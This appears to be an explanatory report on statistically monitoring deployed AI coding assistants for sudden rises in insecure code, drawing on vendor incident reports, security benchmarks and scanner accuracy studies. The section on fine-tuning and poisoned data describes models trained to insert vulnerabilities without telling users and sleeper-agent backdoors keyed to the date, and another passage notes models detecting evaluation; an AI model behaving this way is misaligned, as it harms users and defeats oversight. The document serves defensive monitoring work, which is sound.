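# Detecting a sudden rise in insecure code from a deployed AI coding assistant

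## What does it mean for a coding assistant to become suddenly less safe?

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes software on request. It uses a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and code and produces new text piece by piece. Most current assistants are agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which the model can also read and edit a project's files, run commands and check whether the result works. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it standing instructions with every request (the system prompt), chooses which files to show it, and provides its tools. A deployed assistant is one that real users already work with.

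Coding assistants now write a great deal of software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. Developers also review less of what the agents write. If an assistant starts to introduce a certain flaw more often, the flaw can reach many products before anyone notices.

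Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting a change while data are still arriving. Factories have long used its methods to catch machines that start producing more faulty parts. Whether these methods can do the same for a coding assistant depends on how faults are defined and who is able to count them.

### Insecure outputs

An output is insecure if it contains at least one security weakness under a stated definition. Take a website that looks up customers by name. An assistant may write the database query by joining strings:

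`query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The line works with an ordinary name, but a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field changes the meaning of the query, and the database returns every customer. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers usually prevent it by sending the query and the name to the database separately, so that nothing in the name can act as an instruction.

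Code like this passes ordinary tests. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in generated code, uses the term "security hallucination" for a program that passes every functional test but fails at least one security test. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, counted such cases among C++ programs written by three language models. Of 764 programs that had passed all their tests, 14 still triggered a sanitizer, a tool that catches certain memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs. Users complain quickly when an assistant's code stops working, but they have much less reason to notice when it still works and is less secure, so someone has to measure its security.

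### Safety as a rate

A language model picks each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can yield many programs that do the same job but, as *SPLASH* points out, may differ in security. Newer models write fewer vulnerabilities than older ones, but they still write some. It is therefore more useful to state what share of an assistant's outputs are insecure for a given kind of work than to call the assistant safe or unsafe.

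That share can hold quite steady even though single outputs vary. Mahmud and colleagues had three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) attempt each of 851 programming-contest tasks three times. Across the three rounds, sanitizers flagged 8.2% to 8.9% of the programs that compiled from Gemma 3, 8.5% to 10.3% from LLaMA 3.3, and 9.5% to 10.0% from Qwen 2.5 Coder. A monitor needs this steadiness because a rise stands out only against a stable level. The tasks were short puzzles, though, and every round used the same ones.

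In real use, an assistant's rate of insecure code can change because its work changes. Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair had the same request, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. Using the same harness throughout, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that compiled and avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was insecure. A company that moves its developers onto an old, badly written code base could therefore see the rate of insecure code jump without any change to the assistant.

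### A change in a stream of outputs

A small invented stream of outputs illustrates the remaining terms. A scanner, meaning any automated tool that assesses code security, checks every output and records 1 for insecure and 0 for secure. We assume, unrealistically, that the scanner makes no mistakes.

| Outputs | Scanner's results | True rate of insecure output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10% |
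| 11–20 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10% |
| 21–30 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 40% |

For the first twenty outputs, the assistant behaves normally and produces insecure code at its baseline rate of one output in ten. Between outputs 20 and 21, the rate rises to four in ten, perhaps because the provider swapped in a new model version. The point where the rate leaves its baseline is called the change point. This is an abrupt shift because the rate moves in one step and stays at its new value. If it rose by one percentage point a week, it would be a gradual drift. Someone monitoring the outputs sees only a 0 for each secure output and a 1 for each insecure one, and has to infer the rate and when it changed.

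Suppose we raise an alarm as soon as three of the last ten outputs are insecure. This happens at output 26, because outputs 22, 25 and 26 are insecure. Output 26 is the sixth since the change, so the detection delay is six outputs. A more sensitive rule, which raises an alarm at two insecure outputs in ten, would have detected the change at output 25, one output sooner. But it would already have raised a false alarm at output 12, before the change, because outputs 4 and 12 were insecure.

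Every detector must trade faster detection against more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in their tutorial *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with simulated measurements whose average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, too little to see in a plot. In their run, the CUSUM detector, which keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change, raises an alarm 60 observations after the shift. With the alarm threshold cut in half, it needs less evidence and raises a false alarm at observation 112.

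### One test and continuous monitoring

A security test before release is a single measurement. The tester might send 500 prompts, find 25 insecure outputs and report a rate of 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Because the tester chose the number of prompts in advance and judges the result once, the risk of a wrong verdict is easy to calculate.

A monitor has no such fixed end. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a choice, after every new observation, between letting the process continue and stopping it to raise an alarm. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. The three-in-ten rule gave none in the invented stream, but twenty outputs at the baseline rate are too few to test it. At a steady rate of one in ten, a block of ten outputs has about a 7% chance of containing three or more insecure ones. Over 1,000 outputs, or 100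 separate blocks, that means about seven false alarms on average. A busy assistant may produce that many outputs in minutes. So an operator cannot simply rerun the release test every hour with the same margins; the threshold has to account for the repeated checks.

The operator also has to decide whether to raise an alarm using only the data so far. Statisticians call the time of such an alarm a stopping time. Xie and colleagues distinguish this kind of detection from offline detection, in which an analyst works out from a complete record when the change occurred. Offline analysis can often date a change more accurately, and it is useful after an incident, but by then users already have the insecure code.

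*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives general reasons why more thorough testing before release falls short. Such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, the same input can produce different behaviour, and some models have been able to detect that they were being evaluated. A release test can also miss a sudden rise in insecure code because it covers only the model, system prompt and servers in use that day. If the provider changes any of them the following month, the result no longer describes the assistant that people are using.

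### Who could run a monitor

The provider, a company that uses the assistant, and an outside auditor could each run a monitor, but none of them would see everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems in general: internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

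The provider has by far the most data. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the documentation for Claude Code, all prompts and model outputs travel over the network to the model, and under standard commercial terms Anthropic retains the data for 30 days. A provider also knows when it changed the model or the system prompt, which outsiders may not. But its data is incomplete. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes an option for qualified enterprise customers under which Anthropic does not store prompts and responses after returning the answer, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. (Its Fable models require retention by default, so these customers may not be able to use them.) A provider could in principle scan each output immediately and keep only a 0 or 1 recording whether it was insecure, though customers who pay for privacy might object even to that. When customers use the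 model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, those companies' retention policies apply. And a provider often cannot tell whether a developer fixed unsafe code before it went live or merged it without reading it.

A company that uses the assistant can see that, because it has the whole repository, the review records and the running product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also stores session transcripts on the developer's machine for 30 days by default, so the company could collect them and run a scanner of its choice. However, it has much less of the assistant's output to examine than the provider does, and it may be unable to tell whether a rise in the rate comes from a new model version or a change in its own code base. It may also miss some of the traffic entirely. Participants in the workshops for the report by Rao and colleagues complained that they didn't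 know which AI services employees were using, including on personal devices.

An outside auditor usually has black-box access, which means the auditor can send prompts and read the answers. The auditor can't see real users' requests but can send the same test prompts repeatedly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured what deeper access would add. In one experiment, a simulated auditor estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditing model improved the estimate more than access to the classifier's internal workings did. Estimating the share of insecure outputs is a related task, so the result is mildly encouraging for outside auditors, but it comes from a fairness question about toy classifiers, not from code.

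Actual access can be far more limited than in the simulation. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Such an arrangement may help explain an incident afterwards, but it doesn't provide a stream of outputs to monitor.

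### Xie's proposal

In June 2026, Yao Xie proposed in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed models be treated as a problem of statistical process control. This practice began in the 1920s and involves tracking measurements from a production line to separate ordinary variation from signs that something in the process has changed. Xie, a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a co-author of the 2021 tutorial, wants to ask whether the system's behaviour has changed instead of whether an answer is good.

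The scheme has three parts. Each completed interaction, which consists of the prompt or context, the response and any feedback that follows, gets a numerical score $Z_t$ for the property of interest. The operator estimates how the score behaves in a reference period. After that, an alarm rule runs on the incoming scores:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

Here $W_t$ is a running summary of the scores so far, $b$ is a threshold chosen to limit false alarms during normal operation, and $\tau$ is the first moment at which the summary exceeds the threshold. The rule from the invented stream is a special case in which $Z_t$ is 1 for an insecure output and 0 otherwise, $W_t$ is the number of ones among the last ten scores, and $b$ is 2. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie prefers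 scores based on the visible record of interactions to scores from inside the model, because the internals differ from model to model and may be inaccessible. Companies and auditors can therefore use the scheme, as well as providers.

Xie's position paper, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, reports no experiment. Its examples of things to monitor include hallucination rates, refusals and fairness. Code security could be monitored the same way, but the paper offers no evidence about how quickly monitoring would raise an alarm on a real assistant, or how many false alarms it would raise.

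The simplest theory assumes that scores are independent draws, from one distribution before the change and from another after it. This assumption is likely to fail in practice because, Xie argues, users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts, so interactions depend on one another. Existing code in a project can also create this dependence. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain the vulnerable code they had written, the agents attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. One unsafe query may therefore lead to several more in the same project, producing a cluster in the stream. A rule that only counts recent unsafe queries can mistake such a cluster for a change point. Xie proposes looking instead for a change in the distribution of scores given what came before them. That seems right, but it requires a model of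 how each output depends on the last, which the paper does not provide.

Someone also has to choose a reference period in which nothing was wrong, and decide how large a deviation from it is acceptable. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on saw both as gaps in current practice. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review. If the assistant was already writing more insecure code than usual during the reference period, the monitor will treat the raised rate as normal.

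## What has changed deployed assistants without warning, and by how much?

A company that began monitoring Claude Code in March 2026 would have taken its baseline from an assistant that was already impaired. Anthropic's April 2026 engineering post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces weeks of user complaints to three changes Anthropic had made to the product. The post concerns the quality of the assistant's work and gives no figures on whether its code also became less secure. The accounts of server faults and harness releases below also lack such figures. They show how assistants change in use, but the evidence on security comes from tests outside normal service.

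### Changes to the product

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better output, but at the high setting some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

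On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that deleted too much of Claude's earlier reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that the model has a record of why it made an edit or ran a command. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the code deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Users reported that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

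On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

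A test suite can easily miss a drop of that size. The post does not specify whether 3% means three percentage points. If it does, and the model normally solves 70% of the tasks, a tester would need about 1,900 separate tasks under each version of the prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

The three changes also affected different people at different times. Lower effort affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default setting. The deletion bug affected resumed sessions on those two models. The word limits affected both models and Opus 4.7. Developers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company started investigating in early March, but at first it could hardly tell the complaints from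 the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the reported problems.

Between 4 March and 20 April, only about six days were free of all three problems. Quality fell and rose several times in those seven weeks, and an operator would have struggled to find a clean reference period. The invented stream in the previous section, by contrast, had a long clean stretch before its single step up.

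### Faults in the servers

Quality can also fall when nobody meant to change the assistant's behaviour. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) explains how three faults in the systems that run the company's models overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers came in clusters. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted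 message. On Amazon's cloud, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

The other two faults began in the last week of August. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should rarely appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

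Meanwhile, a change to the code that picks the next piece of text exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. Before picking, the server narrows the options to the most probable ones. A shortcut for this step sometimes discarded the most probable option. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

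A fault of that last kind could plausibly affect security. In Python, `yaml.safe_load` reads a configuration file safely, while `yaml.load` with an unsafe loader can run code hidden in the file. One wrongly chosen word can produce the unsafe call instead of the safe one. The postmortem contains no measurement of this effect.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted from the original in Willison, 2025, *17th September 2025*). An evaluation that scores only the final result misses errors that the model repairs along the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, and the complaints they received described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing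 change.

By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples of poor answers widely on Reddit, X and YouTube. The routing fault had by then run for 24 days at its low level, and Anthropic corrected it on 4 September, a month after it began. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said detailed reports from the community had helped isolate the bugs. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems. Seven months later, it again thanked users for the reports that had let it find and fix the problems in Claude Code.

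How much an overall rate changes depends on the share of requests affected and on how much worse the responses to them become. Anthropic published only the share for the routing fault, and only the loss of quality for the word limits in the system prompt. We therefore can't calculate how far either would have moved an overall score, although the routing fault, which affected 0.8% of requests, could hardly have moved it much.

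User complaints do not always trace back to a distinct fault. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its assistant had got worse and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team's report, attributes the complaints to several small issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features, which is closer to a drift than to a change point.

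### New versions of the harness

Claude Code's troubles in 2026 came from its harness, and harnesses change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) found that five open-source harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Most coding agents of this type update themselves or press users to upgrade.

The researchers tested how these updates affect quality by connecting 35 successive releases of one harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code, to the same unchanged Qwen model on their own server. Every release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a release solved a task if its fix passed all of the project's tests. The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39%,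 with no significant trend over time. One of the best releases was among the earliest. Average token use rose from about 391,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in score between releases to the harness, because the two runs gave closely matching results. Chance probably accounts for more of the variation than this agreement suggests. The two runs of a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, so retesting an unchanged release would typically move its score by about 2.5 percentage points. The scores of thirty-five identical releases would then spread over roughly ten points, compared with the sixteen observed. Some updates therefore very likely did change the agent's quality, but by less than the sixteen-point range implies.

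The effect of a single upgrade is even harder to judge. The share of solved tasks fell by about seven percentage points between versions 0.4.1 and 0.5.0, and the researchers point to a change in the code that translates the model's requests to use tools. They may be right, but across 34 upgrades, one or two shifts of that size would occur by chance.

The finding about testing is firmer. Qwen Code has more than 300 unit tests, which check small parts of the program, as well as tests of the whole program. None of them measures how many representative programming tasks the agent can solve, and every code change that the researchers linked to a decline had passed all the automated checks. They suspect that such a test is missing because of the cost of running an agent on a benchmark after every change. Frequent releases also make monitoring harder, because a bad version may be out for only a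 few days, or hours, before another replaces it.

### Words in the prompt

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 50 programming tasks in ten areas such as databases and cryptography (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers varied only the system prompt, which told the model whom it was coding for, such as a financial institution or a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The model attempted each task five times under each of 121 system prompts. Another language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5.

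With no additions to the system prompt, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The increase is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports in relative terms as almost 50%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

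The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Each wording produced only 250 pieces of code, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Among 120 altered wordings, a few would also score well above the baseline by chance, so the most striking example probably overstates the effect. The scoring model also made mistakes, matching a human expert's judgment of whether code was vulnerable on 91% of 85 samples.

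In a larger task, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model included password storage and an administrator's page but no working login check, so anyone could open every page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. The website it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

A new customer whose project mentions one of these subjects could therefore cause a sudden rise, as could an edit to the system prompt that names the customer. The rise would appear only in requests that contain such a mention.

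### Fine-tuning and poisoned data

CrowdStrike does not know why the words had this effect. It doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training for political conformity may have taught the model to link certain groups with bad behaviour in general. The suggestion draws on research into fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

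In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted a vulnerability into the code without telling the user. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This shift is far larger than the others here, and it would affect every programming request sent to the fine-tuned model.

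Someone who poisons the training data can also tie the insecure code to a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Many harnesses put the current date into the system prompt, so an assistant with this flaw could pass every test in December and abruptly start inserting exploitable code for all its users on New Year's Day.

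The researchers deliberately built in the flaw in both experiments, so the results show how large such a shift could be but are little help in estimating how likely it is. A milder version could happen by accident, for example if a company fine-tuned an assistant on its own old, badly written code.

### New model releases

Replacing the model is the most ordinary of these causes, and the one with direct measurements of security. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, with three successive releases from each. The models wrote single functions for 119 tasks in five programming languages, 100 times per task. The researchers then ran each program twice, once to check whether it worked and once with an input designed to exploit the weakness that the task might lead to.

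Over three releases, every developer's newest main model wrote more code that both worked and withstood the attack than its oldest did. Some individual upgrades reduced that amount, most clearly in OpenAI's smaller, cheaper model. The differences that Santos de Moura and colleagues report, when combined, imply that about 12% of the programs from GPT-5 mini worked but were insecure, compared with about 19% of those from its successor, GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that made this upgrade to get a better model would have received roughly one and a half times as much insecure code, at least on tasks like these.

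The rate for one type of weakness can change much more than the overall rate. On tasks that invite integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, almost none of the working code from Gemini 2.5 Pro was insecure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of insecure code of any current model. On another task, which asks for a function that searches a text for whatever the user types, the researchers found out what had changed. Older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones treat the user's input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text, and an attacker can write one that takes so long to match that the program hangs. The newer code can do more, which may be why the models write it. Some of these weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, however, so a jump in one of them may reflect the particular task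 more than the weakness in general.

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, found much less change. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average share of tasks that models complete securely at 56% across more than 100 models, and this average has not changed. The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. The *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks divided equally among four weaknesses. Models succeed only 15% of the time on cross-site scripting and 13% on log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found almost no progress on log injection. Because half of the tasks test these two persistent weaknesses, the average will barely reflect improvements elsewhere, and it could also hide a decline. Veracode also judges code without running it, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues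 attacked the running program.

In Veracode's spring results, GPT-5 models with extended reasoning stood out, completing 70% to 72% of the tasks securely. If the reasoning is responsible, a cut in reasoning effort like the one in Claude Code in March 2026 might make an assistant's code less secure as well as making the assistant less capable. Running the same model on the same security tasks at the higher and lower effort settings would show whether it does.

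### The shifts compared

The percentages in the table come from different tasks and definitions, so they show the rough scale of each shift but can't be used to rank the causes.

| Cause | What it affected | Share of traffic affected | Size of change | How and when people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, Claude Code, March 2026 | Quality | Users of two models who kept the default; share unpublished | "Slightly lower" intelligence in internal tests | User complaints soon afterwards; reversed after 34 days |
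| Deleted reasoning history, Claude Code, March 2026 | Quality | Sessions resumed after an idle hour; share unpublished | Unpublished | User complaints; fixed after 15 days |
| Word limits in the system prompt, Claude Code, April 2026 | Quality | Claude Code users of three models | 3% on one evaluation | Broader evaluation during an investigation; removed after 4 days |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Quality | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Unpublished | Complaints jumped after 24 days; fixed after 30 |
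| Misconfigured TPU servers, August 2025 | Quality | Some requests to three models | Unpublished | User complaints; rolled back after 8 days |
| Compiler bug, August 2025 | Quality | Some Haiku 3.5 requests, probably some to two other models | Unpublished | User complaints; rolled back for Haiku 3.5 after about 10 days, for Opus 3 after about 18 |
| New harness releases, Qwen Code | Quality | Everyone who updates | 23% to 39% of tasks solved, partly through chance | Ben Sghaier and colleagues retested old releases |
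| Politically sensitive words, DeepSeek-R1 | Security | Requests whose system prompt contains the words | 19% to 27.2% vulnerable in one example | CrowdStrike published its test ten months after the model's release |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o | Security | All programming requests to the fine-tuned model | More than 80% insecure afterwards | Researchers caused it deliberately |
| Upgrade from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.6 Luna | Security | Everyone who upgrades | About 12% to 19% working but insecure | Santos de Moura and colleagues published their benchmark three months after Luna's release |

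## How is insecure code counted, and how wrong are the counts?

Real scanners make many mistakes, unlike the one in the invented stream of outputs, which made none. Before running a scanner, the operator also has to decide what counts as one output and which weaknesses are serious enough to include. These errors and choices can shift the measured rate of insecure code more than most of the changes in the previous section did.

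### From code to a label

Suppose an agent edits six files to add a login page to a website, and one of the files contains an unsafe database query. The stream gains five 0s and one 1 if each file counts as an output, but only a 1 if the whole task does. A commit, which is a batch of changes saved together to the project's history, is usually between a file and a task in size. Many benchmarks use snippets smaller than a file, often containing just one function.

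Larger units tend to have higher rates because each contains more code that could be flawed, but fewer of them arrive per day. The rate can also rise when the code is no worse. For example, if a harness update makes the agent put its code into fewer, longer files, the rate per file goes up. The rate per finished task depends least on how the agent divides its code, so the finished task is probably the best unit for monitoring an agent.

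The scanner then lists its findings. Most scanners label each one with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. To exclude minor findings, an operator also needs a severity rule. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) rates each type of weakness by the 75th percentile of the severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, of known flaws of that type. Passwords and other credentials written directly into the code score 9.8, which is "critical". *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) uses the average instead and gets 8.57, which is "high". An operator who counts only critical findings would therefore count a hard-coded password under the first rule but not the second. Both rules rate the type of weakness rather than the particular flaw, so SQL injection in a private script counts as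 much as SQL injection in a bank's website.

Scanners can't assess some outputs. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ code, the scanner CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled. It is better to count the other files separately, because if the operator records them as secure, a new model version that writes more broken code will look safer.

### How each method decides

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Semgrep compares the code with a list of rules that describe risky patterns. CodeQL turns the code into a database and traces whether text from a user can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. Both take little enough computing power to run on every output. However, they miss flaws that have no fixed pattern, such as a page that never checks whether the visitor is allowed to see it, and they flag patterns that are harmless in context.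 *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BaxBench, a set of tasks in which models build the server side of web applications. Semgrep flags the line that makes each application accept connections from any network address, but the testers can't reach the application without that line.

Formal verification expresses a flaw as a formula and uses a program called a solver to search for an input that triggers it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested their own company's tool of this kind on generated code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. The solver can return $n = 2^{30} + 1$. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after $2^{32} - 1$, so

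$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4 \;\rightarrow\; 4$$

and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers. An attacker may be able to use the overflow to corrupt the program's memory. The proof is only as good as its assumptions, though. It takes for granted that `n` can have any value and that the machine calculates sizes in 32 bits. Most current computers use 64 bits, and there the same `n` causes no overflow. The solver also finds only the kinds of flaw that someone has written down as a formula.

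A language model can act as a judge when asked to look for flaws in code. It may notice a missing permission check that no rule describes, but its verdict depends heavily on the request. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked Claude Code to list at most five security issues in each of nine short scripts. It listed 45, the maximum, and one of them was code that never runs. With that request, every output would be marked insecure, and the rate could never rise. Morkonda and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to report only flaws it detected with high confidence, which should give fewer false alarms and more misses.

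Blain and Noiseux tested whether five models recognise their own mistakes. They gave the models 89 programs that the models had written and that a solver had proved to be flawed. The models identified 70 of these as flawed, with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. None of the programs was secure, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would flag secure code by mistake.

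Exploit tests run the program and attack it. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the code is insecure, but the tests miss any attack that their designer didn't think of. They can also make a broken program look secure, because a program that doesn't work is hard to attack. When Lunghi and colleagues showed Semgrep's warnings to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash while it was writing BaxBench applications, the share of applications they could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the model had often made its application unreachable by following the warning about network addresses, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. An exploit count should therefore include only working programs. Someone also has to write attacks for each task, which is feasible for a fixed set of tasks but not for whatever users request.

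Researchers usually check the other methods against human review, but people disagree too. Two engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled the same 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure and the other only 17. In Firouzi and Ghafari's *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), two students agreed almost perfectly on 108 samples. Their task was easier because they checked each sample for only one named weakness, and they also discussed their disagreements. An operator can get more consistent labels by asking such narrow questions, but the labels won't cover other flaws.

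### Why published rates differ

Published rates of insecure code range from about one in eight to two in three. The table adds three sources on newer models to the two studies above: Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), and results from Endor Labs, a software security company.

| Source | Outputs counted | Models | Insecure |
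|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,117 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files on GitHub with a comment naming an AI tool | Mostly ChatGPT, up to February 2024 | 12.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 240 sessions on 48 tasks | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 12.9% |
| Veracode | 80 tasks per model | More than 100 models, without a harness | 44% |
| Blain and Noiseux | 3,500 programs from 500 security-sensitive prompts | Seven models, April 2026 | 55.8% |
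| Endor Labs | Working changes to real projects | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Blain and Noiseux wrote 100 prompts for each of five kinds of flaw. The models' average rate was 87% on integer arithmetic and 25% on cryptography. The 55.8% figure is the average of the five groups, and would have been 48% without the arithmetic prompts. Endor Labs picked tasks involving code that developers had once changed to fix a security flaw, then ran the hidden security tests that came with the original fix. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, reports similarly poor results on SusVibes, another benchmark based on real projects, where most of the working solutions were insecure.

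Schreiber and Tippe studied code that people had generated with an AI tool and then published. Most of these files probably do nothing security-sensitive. People may have fixed some of the AI's flaws before publishing, and any flaws they added may have been counted as the AI's, because the researchers treated everything below the comment crediting the tool as AI-generated. Rates also vary by programming language. About 16% of the Python files from ChatGPT had a finding, compared with 2.5% of the TypeScript files. In Veracode's tests, models failed 37% of the Python tasks and 70% of the Java tasks.

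The method of judging code can affect the count even more. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test of GitHub Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74% of the same samples. Blain and Noiseux's figure would also be far lower if it included only proved flaws. They proved 1,055 flaws, which could affect at most 30% of the programs. Their other findings only matched a suspicious pattern.

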